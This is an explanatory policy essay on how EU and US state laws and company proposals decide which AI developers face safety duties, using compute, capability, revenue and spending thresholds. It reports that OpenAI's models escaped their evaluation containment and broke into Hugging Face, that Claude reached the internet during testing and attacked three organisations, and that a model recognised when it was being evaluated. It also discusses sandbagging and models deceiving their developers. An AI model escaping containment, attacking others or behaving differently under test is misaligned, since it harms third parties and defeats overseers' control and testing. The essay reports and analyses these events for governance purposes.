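Article 55 is short, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts submitted the Code to the Commission on July 10, 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The Commission and the member states accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the upper tier.

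That chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory has to examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could happen, tests whether the model could contribute to it, and compares the result with an acceptable level of risk. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. It describes its general method in a written framework and reports on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The safeguards depend on what the developer finds, as Heim and Koessler wanted, but the developer also decides what level of risk is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's supervision.

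The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and the European Commission names it first when introducing its guidelines, but it is not one of the four risks. Developers must still look for systemic risks beyond the four, but they have more say over which of these they examine closely. Carey's complaint that the drafts favoured risks that engineers can measure therefore also applies to the final text.

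Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign must show that it complies by other means, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign.

Before the drafters finished, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts which safeguards they expected to work. The experts rated 27 measures against four risks taken from the Act's preamble: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical to nuclear threats, and harmful bias and discrimination. Three measures stood out:

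| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |

At least 91 percent of the experts thought each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

These are opinions about measures, many of which nobody had yet tried at scale. Uuk and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them, so the answers don't account for much of what usually goes wrong. Only 7.9 percent of the experts, or six people, worked in industry. The respondents seem especially overoptimistic about audits, since the European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that the market for outside evaluators was still developing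 and that their methods might be inconsistent.

Still, the survey supports the general approach of Article 55, which requires both risk assessment and incident reporting. It offers less support for the Code's list of four risks. The experts rated no measures against loss of control, which is on the list, but they did rate measures against discrimination, which the list omits.

### Why 10^25, and why some governments want it higher

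Compute entered the negotiations over the Act late, in 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article written in the weeks after the political agreement that December, traces the idea to the research centre where Heim and Koessler worked. A prominent paper in July 2023 had suggested 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple rule for identifying models that might be dangerous. The EU's negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26 and settled on 10^25. According to the article, it was unclear how 10^25 related to danger, or whether "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities in the paper meant the same as "high-impact" ones in the law. The article also predicted that the threshold would become less useful as smaller models improved.

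At first, the 10^25 FLOP threshold covered only a handful of leading models. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler had found one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported crossing it, and estimates that put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it too. But the compute used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continues for three years, the largest training run will be 64 times bigger, and a threshold set at the frontier will be far below it. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

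France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported revising the threshold.

The argument that a fixed threshold would burden more companies over time has some force, because chips get cheaper and more companies can afford a 10^25 FLOP training run each year. But Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips don't make the resulting model safer. A government that raises the threshold for this reason is accepting more risk to reduce bureaucracy, and should say so. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

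A stronger argument for raising the threshold is that the Act's own standard for high-impact capabilities will move as models improve, as the Commission accepts. A model at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it, so a fixed threshold covers models that no longer meet the standard.

How convincing that argument is depends on the harm. The Act applies the same moving standard to pathogens and hacking, but an old model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous. One that can help with hacking may well become less dangerous, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws it could exploit.

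The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole law, but it has been slow to do so. In July 2025 it planned to brief the member states that September. An internal note from February 2026 listed the review among the year's priorities but put aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to an update. Its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

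The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, did not change Article 51. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still sets the training-compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The law also kept August 2 as the date when enforcement against model developers starts.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since that date, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can fine a company just for refusing to answer. Developers that put models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to make them comply.

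The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of upper-tier models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it find models below the threshold that nobody has to report.

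The first serious test of the rules involves two frontier companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. Officially, the Commission has said only that it is assessing their replies.

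It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during testing.

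The Commission has counterarguments. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins when its main training run starts, and developers must report cyberattacks related to the model. A model also counts as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it provides to others. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

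If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, a developer would have to notify the Commission about a model before training it, but the Article 55 duties would not cover what the model did in the laboratory before release. The EU would then lose much of the advantage of using compute as a trigger, and raising or lowering the 10^25 FLOP threshold would not change that.

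## The case for regulating by what a model can do

OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems because they were good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A regulator who knew only how much compute had gone into training them might have guessed that they had this ability, but could not have been sure. People who want to regulate by capability would have a developer's duties begin when its model can, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers at scale, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

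Governor Newsom raised the same issue when he vetoed SB 1047, asking whether "we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", meaning cost and computation. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the following month, quotes him but defends compute thresholds as the best tool for limiting the burden of regulation. The argument continued in June 2026 between Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI. Achiam criticised FLOP-based rules and Shavit replied, in an exchange that linked to the article.

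OpenAI bases its own safety rules on what its models can do. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which abilities the company looks for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI took some of the criteria from Meta's framework and modelled two of its internal reports on Anthropic's. It wants governments to take a similar approach. In its *Public policy agenda*, the company asks for a federal law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models. It also wants the law to override state laws on the same risks, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome as well as a view about safety.

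States have already based legislation on developers' own practices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the more modest state bills, which mirrored industry practice, became law while the most demanding ones failed. California's SB 53 is an example. According to a State Assembly committee analysis from July 2025, amendments to the bill required large developers to state their own capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeds them, but the bill did not prescribe particular standards. The law uses compute to determine which models it covers and lets developers decide which capabilities count as dangerous.

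### From a harm to a safeguard

Setting a capability threshold means naming a harm, describing the ability that would make it possible, choosing tests for that ability, deciding what result meets the threshold, and attaching safeguards to that result. OpenAI did all of this for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, but some parts of the process were much firmer than others.

The harm is fairly well defined. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company closely tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure it, people could not already do the same damage with the tools of about 2021, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI tracks three areas on this basis: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's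 ability to speed up AI research. In cybersecurity, the worst outcome it describes is someone hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

These criteria exclude most of the harms to users described earlier. A chatbot that makes people emotionally dependent harms them slowly and one at a time, so the harm would not meet the criteria even if it affected millions of people. OpenAI says it deals with lesser harms by other means. A legislature that copied the framework would still need separate rules for those harms.

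OpenAI describes two levels of ability for each area, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches the Critical level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

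OpenAI tested Astra using public benchmarks, private benchmarks and expert judgement, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. A perfect score gives limited information, because a far more capable model would get the same one. A benchmark also does not establish that a model can break into "many" real systems, so the experts' judgement mattered a good deal.

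The threshold is the weakest part of this approach. OpenAI's definition has no number in it, and words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for argument. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for giving no details of the capability tests. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. On September 1, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Acting when Critical capability cannot be ruled out is sensible, for statistical reasons explained below, but it also shows how much depends on the people who decide. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

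The safeguards for the Critical level did not exist when OpenAI set the threshold. The April 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. By September 2026, OpenAI had chosen safeguards for Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the saved copies of the model, and closer monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and had paused some training, including work on Astra, after the Hugging Face incident. The company accepted that the limits would also block some legitimate work by people defending their own systems. It released Astra two days after declaring it Critical, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview*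 (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections.

OpenAI was open about all this, and its safeguards may well be good, but the company itself set the threshold, ran the tests, designed the safeguards and decided that they were enough. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which made the same point, proposes a public registry of the models that have crossed important thresholds and the tests behind each classification. That would at least let outsiders compare one company's "Critical" rating with another's.

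### Dangerous compared with what?

Every capability threshold needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines whether a model stays above the threshold as its competitors improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a moving baseline, defining a general-purpose model or system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Early drafts of SB 1047 used a fixed baseline. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the bill at first covered models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024.

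| Definition | What it compares the model with | An unchanged model, as others improve |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "high-impact capabilities" | The most advanced models | Can drop out |
| Brundage and colleagues, "frontier" | The state of the art, with a year's allowance | Drops out when it falls more than a year behind |
| SB 1047, early draft | What 10^26 FLOP would have achieved in 2024 | Stays in |
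| OpenAI, High level in biology | Help a novice could get from the tools of 2021 | Stays in |

The moving definition suits Brundage and colleagues' purpose of deciding whose safety practices outside auditors should examine. Qualified auditors are scarce, and dropping older models from the definition keeps their workload manageable. The definition also requires only a ranking of models, with no judgement about how dangerous any of them is. That is a weakness if the aim is to prevent a particular harm. In 2019 the definition would have covered models that struggled to keep a story consistent for a page, and today it would stop covering a model that can help a novice make a pathogen once that model was more than a year behind the field.

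A fixed baseline avoids this but is harder to apply. Under an early version of SB 1047, a developer would have had to estimate what a 10^26 FLOP model could do in 2024, when even models above 10^25 were rare. The legislature dropped that clause and required both 10^26 FLOP and a training cost above $100 million, so a more efficient model with the same abilities would not have been covered. Either kind of threshold is somewhat arbitrary near the cutoff, but so is a speed limit, as LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out in its comments on the draft California report.

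OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to humans. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). One of the measures would be perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be.

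Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, lies between compute and capability. In the earlier illustration with correlations of 0.8, starting from perplexity instead of compute removes one link from the chain and raises the correlation with risk from about 0.5 to 0.64. Perplexity is still an indirect sign of danger, though. Companies would also have to score their models on the same text, and that text could not be in any model's training data.

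### What a clean test result proves

If a model writes a working exploit during a test, the matter is settled, because the ability plainly exists. If it fails, the tester has learned much less. How much less is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model does something dangerous with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing nothing in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

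(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, if users send a million similar requests a day, as many as 100 a day could go wrong.

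An attacker can find an ability that a tester missed by making more attempts. If a model succeeds in writing a certain exploit once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 90 percent chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of at least one, which may be all he needs. This is a good reason for a developer to add safeguards when it cannot rule out an ability, as OpenAI did in August, rather than wait for proof that the model has it. It is also a problem for bills in Congress that would require government approval before release, since an official who demanded proof of safety could be asking for more trials than anyone can run.

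The trials also have to resemble real use. A tester who writes 300 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times has 30,000 trials. But if the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, those trials count as only 300, and the result supports a rate below 1 in 100.

A more serious problem is that some models can tell a test from real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated. Running more tests won't help if a model behaves better in them than in real use.

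OpenAI's framework covers part of this under the term "sandbagging", meaning a model's ability and tendency to perform differently in an evaluation than it would under real conditions. The company would either find a test that draws out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper limit on that ability. The second option is workable, but the limit is an estimate and will sometimes put a harmless model under heavy safeguards, which is the same complaint critics make about compute thresholds.

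Brundage and colleagues argue that testing a model in isolation can't establish that a company is safe, because harm also depends on the company's computers, its security and how its managers make decisions. They want auditors to examine the inside of the model and the training process, read governance records and interview staff. Of their four levels of assurance, they recommend the lowest, which matches the best of current practice, for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two. They also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, since a small update to a model can make a report misleading within days.

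Testing can itself do damage. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the Hugging Face break-in happened during its own cybersecurity evaluations. It had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full abilities, and the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. Testers may underestimate a model if they leave its safeguards on, but removing them safely requires very good containment. So at least some duties have to apply before anyone knows what a model can do. OpenAI seems to have accepted this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That duty would begin with the training run, regardless of later test results.

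### Who does the testing, and on which models

Any law that covers only models with a dangerous ability has a circular problem. The regulator must test a model to find out whether the law covers it, but needs a legal basis to run that test. President Trump's order of June 2026 avoids the problem by keeping the government's review voluntary.

The usual reply is to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what happens next. Heim and Koessler give compute this role of first filter. An early version of SB 1047 worked this way. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a developer whose model was above the compute threshold but had no hazardous capability could claim an exemption from all duties under the bill. Legislators later removed the exemption. The essay's author thought this made the bill more expensive without making anyone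 safer, which seems right if compute is meant to be a first filter.

Regulating models by what they can do would require a lot of testing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. If a thorough evaluation took one team four weeks, that team would need about eight to 24 years to test them all. Many of these models will probably be related closely enough to share tests, and a higher compute threshold would reduce the number to evaluate, but neither would help with small, dangerous models below the threshold.

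The EU's AI Office has the legal power to test models itself, but it is also counting on outside evaluators and is still deciding who qualifies. At a workshop in July 2026, it showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Its report on the workshop, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, came out on October 21, more than two months after enforcement began, and the Office describes the views in it as subject to change. Evaluators would need expertise in the relevant field and would have to be free of managerial, financial or operational influence from the developer.

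Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, works with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement, as CAISI does in the United States. A developer can presumably withdraw from such an agreement. The institute can therefore help cooperative companies find problems, but voluntary access is a poor basis for a law meant to catch uncooperative ones.

Private assessors are filling some of the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, and it gives outsiders a much closer look than a public benchmark does. The field is small enough that staff of three of the four organisations also helped write the paper by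 Brundage and colleagues that calls for more such work. Assessors who work on a developer's premises, under terms agreed with the developer, may struggle to show the independence that the AI Office wants.

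## The case for regulating the developer rather than the model

The assessors inside OpenAI can examine how the company protects its systems and runs its tests, as well as its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should be equally broad. They propose that a company's duties begin when the company itself reaches a certain size, measured for example by its yearly spending on AI research, and cover its risky activities as a whole. The proposal applies only to the most advanced AI, not to specialised software for tasks such as face recognition or processing insurance claims. Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House after co-writing the paper and now works at OpenAI.

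### Risks that come from the company

Some dangers have little to do with the features of any particular model. A company might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things. Duties that apply only to how models are handled would not cover these dangers.

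Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a very capable autonomous agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. The agent could use the weaker model's knowledge, even though the weaker model might be well below any compute threshold. Several hundred small models working together raise the same problem, because each may have taken little compute to train.

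Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a pill doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's safe product can become risky overnight because of something else the bank does, so American regulators often supervise the whole bank. Similarly, a widely used AI system needs constant monitoring for new kinds of attack, and a flaw in one model can spread if the developer uses that model to build or guard others. The comparison works well for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, but less well for open-weight models, which are more like the pill because the developer can't monitor or repair a downloaded copy.

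A rule about models also has to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers keep adjusting and recombining existing ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a company to disclose at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems. They would not use dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation, partly because a developer whose duties begin when it discovers one has a reason not to look.

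### A year's budget or one training run

A model's training compute depends on what one counts. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data for it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 by the European Commission's method. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning or other modifications but doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its model is below the law's threshold of 10^26.

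Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, how to treat a model that keeps learning after release, and whether to cover a cheaply trained model if a much larger one invented its design. Lawmakers could answer these questions, but different states may choose different answers, and companies can then arrange their training to stay just below a threshold.

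A threshold based on annual spending leaves less room for evasion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Moving work from one stage of training to another doesn't change that total. A company could divide its budget among several subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also estimate that only five to ten American companies are at the frontier, so an evasive reorganisation would be hard to miss.

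Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right about evasion, but spending, the trigger they propose, is not easy to measure either. A company that makes both chatbots and self-driving cars would have to decide which engineers' salaries count as general-purpose AI research. State legislatures have chosen revenue, which is easier to check because companies already keep audited accounts of it. But a company can do years of risky research before it sells anything.

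### How the states combine the two triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including revenue unrelated to AI.

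New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has a similar structure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced the Act's compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue-based one, which covers fewer companies.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compute threshold for a frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
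| Revenue threshold for a large frontier developer | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same figures |
| Main duties of all frontier developers | Basic report on each new model, incident reports | Basic report on each new model, incident reports |
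| Main extra duties of large ones | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, registration with the state |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

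In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's law. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The department will publish a yearly report from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains, large frontier developers face the higher penalty for repeat violations, and the law exempts universities' academic research.

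Illinois passed the third such law, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which Morrison Foerster described in July as a first for a state law.

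California requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report with each new model, containing little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Frontier developers also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. Only the large ones must publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and makes sure its staff carry out the plan. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

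These heavier duties cover much of what Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind, even though a model's training compute is part of the trigger. They call this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step. But SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, so the attorney general can't use it to fine a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident.

The definition of an incident may leave a bigger gap than the revenue threshold. According to the California State Assembly, legislators had by September 2025 limited some categories of "critical safety incident" to events that cause actual harm. The theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control over the model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, without deaths or injuries, would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception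 would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### Anthropic's proposal and three invented companies

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
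- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so which developers the rule covers depends more on company size. This makes the rule more practical. Overseeing every model that Kumar and Manning expect to exceed 10^25 FLOP would be a heavy workload for any regulator, but far fewer companies are likely to earn or spend enough to meet the size threshold.

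Anthropic's proposal would require covered companies to test their models for help with biological weapons, hacking ability, loss of control, and the ability to automate research that could worsen those three risks. Every six months, they would publish a report on these risks, including those from any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they offer to customers. They would hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment and report the theft of a model's parameters within 15 days, even if no one had been hurt. Anthropic wants penalties to rise with a company's global revenue, but it offers only a range of options for how a government might block a dangerous model. The proposal would cover Anthropic's own models, and the company opposes federal override of state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as its proposal.

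Three hypothetical companies show how much the choice of trigger matters. The first, a large incumbent, earns $40 billion a year, including $3 billion from AI, spends $8 billion on AI research, and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The second, a laboratory with no revenue, spends $2 billion of its investors' money each year and has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The third, a small, efficient developer, earns $20 million, spends $60 million, and has trained a very good model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting the chips for that training run would have cost about $21 million.

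| Rule | Large incumbent | Laboratory without revenue | Small, efficient developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE, basic duties | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE, duties of large developers | Yes | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | Yes | No |

California treats the laboratory as a minor company because it has nothing to sell, which is hard to defend when it spends $2 billion a year developing frontier AI. If it earned $600 million in 2027, the heavier duties would start in 2028, perhaps after its riskiest research was over. New York's earlier definition, which was based on compute, might have covered it sooner.

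A spending threshold would fix this, as both Anthropic's proposal and the sample clause show. Another option is to count the money a company has raised, which can be measured even before the company spends it. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, includes more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI among its criteria, with a separate requirement for the capabilities of the company's systems.

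SB 53 gives California an opportunity to make the change. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. Under the law, "large frontier developer" should apply to "well-resourced frontier developers", a description that fits the company. The department must also consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. Companies plan their budgets, so they can predict fairly well whether they will cross a spending threshold, but outsiders would have more trouble checking. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to adopt them. An earlier version of the bill, described in a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis, would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking.

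### Small and foreign developers

Only the EU's rule covers the small developer in the example. If that developer's model can help someone make a pathogen, its small budget does not reduce the potential harm. DeepSeek, the small Chinese company that Bommasani and colleagues cited in arguing against headcount thresholds, shows that a developer can have great influence without being large. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require more legislation.

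Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this too. They reply that the largest developers will still pose distinctive risks, such as highly capable agents that deceive the people training them, and that governments have too few experts to watch every developer. If dangerous capabilities spread to a manageable number of smaller companies, a second company-based law could cover those. If they spread much further, governments might consider strict limits on who can possess powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would invest massively in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risks.

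The reply is convincing for a law whose main purpose is to gather information. New dangers will often appear first at the companies with the largest research programmes, and what a regulator learns there can help it prepare for smaller developers. But the reply is a poor reason to exempt a small company from protecting a model already known to be dangerous. Lawmakers could avoid that exemption by adding a rule based on a model's capabilities that applies to developers of any size. Anthropic allows for a capability threshold later, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

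A state can make a foreign company comply with its rules if the company wants to do business there, but it has little power over one that puts its model's parameters online and has no staff or assets in the state. Basing the rules on compute or capability instead of company size wouldn't solve this. The second half of Anthropic's framework therefore aims to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever the capability comes from.

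### California reconsiders its law

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published on November 10, 2026, is a report on how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks what they say. The first design choice in the report's summary is which companies the law should cover, and Singer and colleagues expect California's early choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. If evidence is the aim, there is a strong case for including the laboratory without revenue, because a company spending $2 billion a year on frontier research will know things the state needs to know.

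Eight days later Governor Newsom released a review by California's Government Operations Agency, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to his office's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, replacing those that companies write for themselves. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare ways to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, which the review calls recursive self-improvement.

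Taken literally, standards for "all AI companies" would go far beyond SB 53, which has no duties for developers below 10^26 FLOP. They would apply to the small developer in the example and perhaps to thousands of companies that only adapt other people's models. The summary gives no compute or revenue threshold for these standards.

The legislation that followed is narrower. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* (2026) that it implements the review's recommendations. The bill would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the figure in Anthropic's proposal, and place evaluators inside frontier companies. The small developer's model, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would be above the new threshold, but Mowshowitz says the bill's meaningful restrictions still fall only on frontier laboratories. Newsweek's *California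 Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a federal discussion draft could override parts of the new California proposals.

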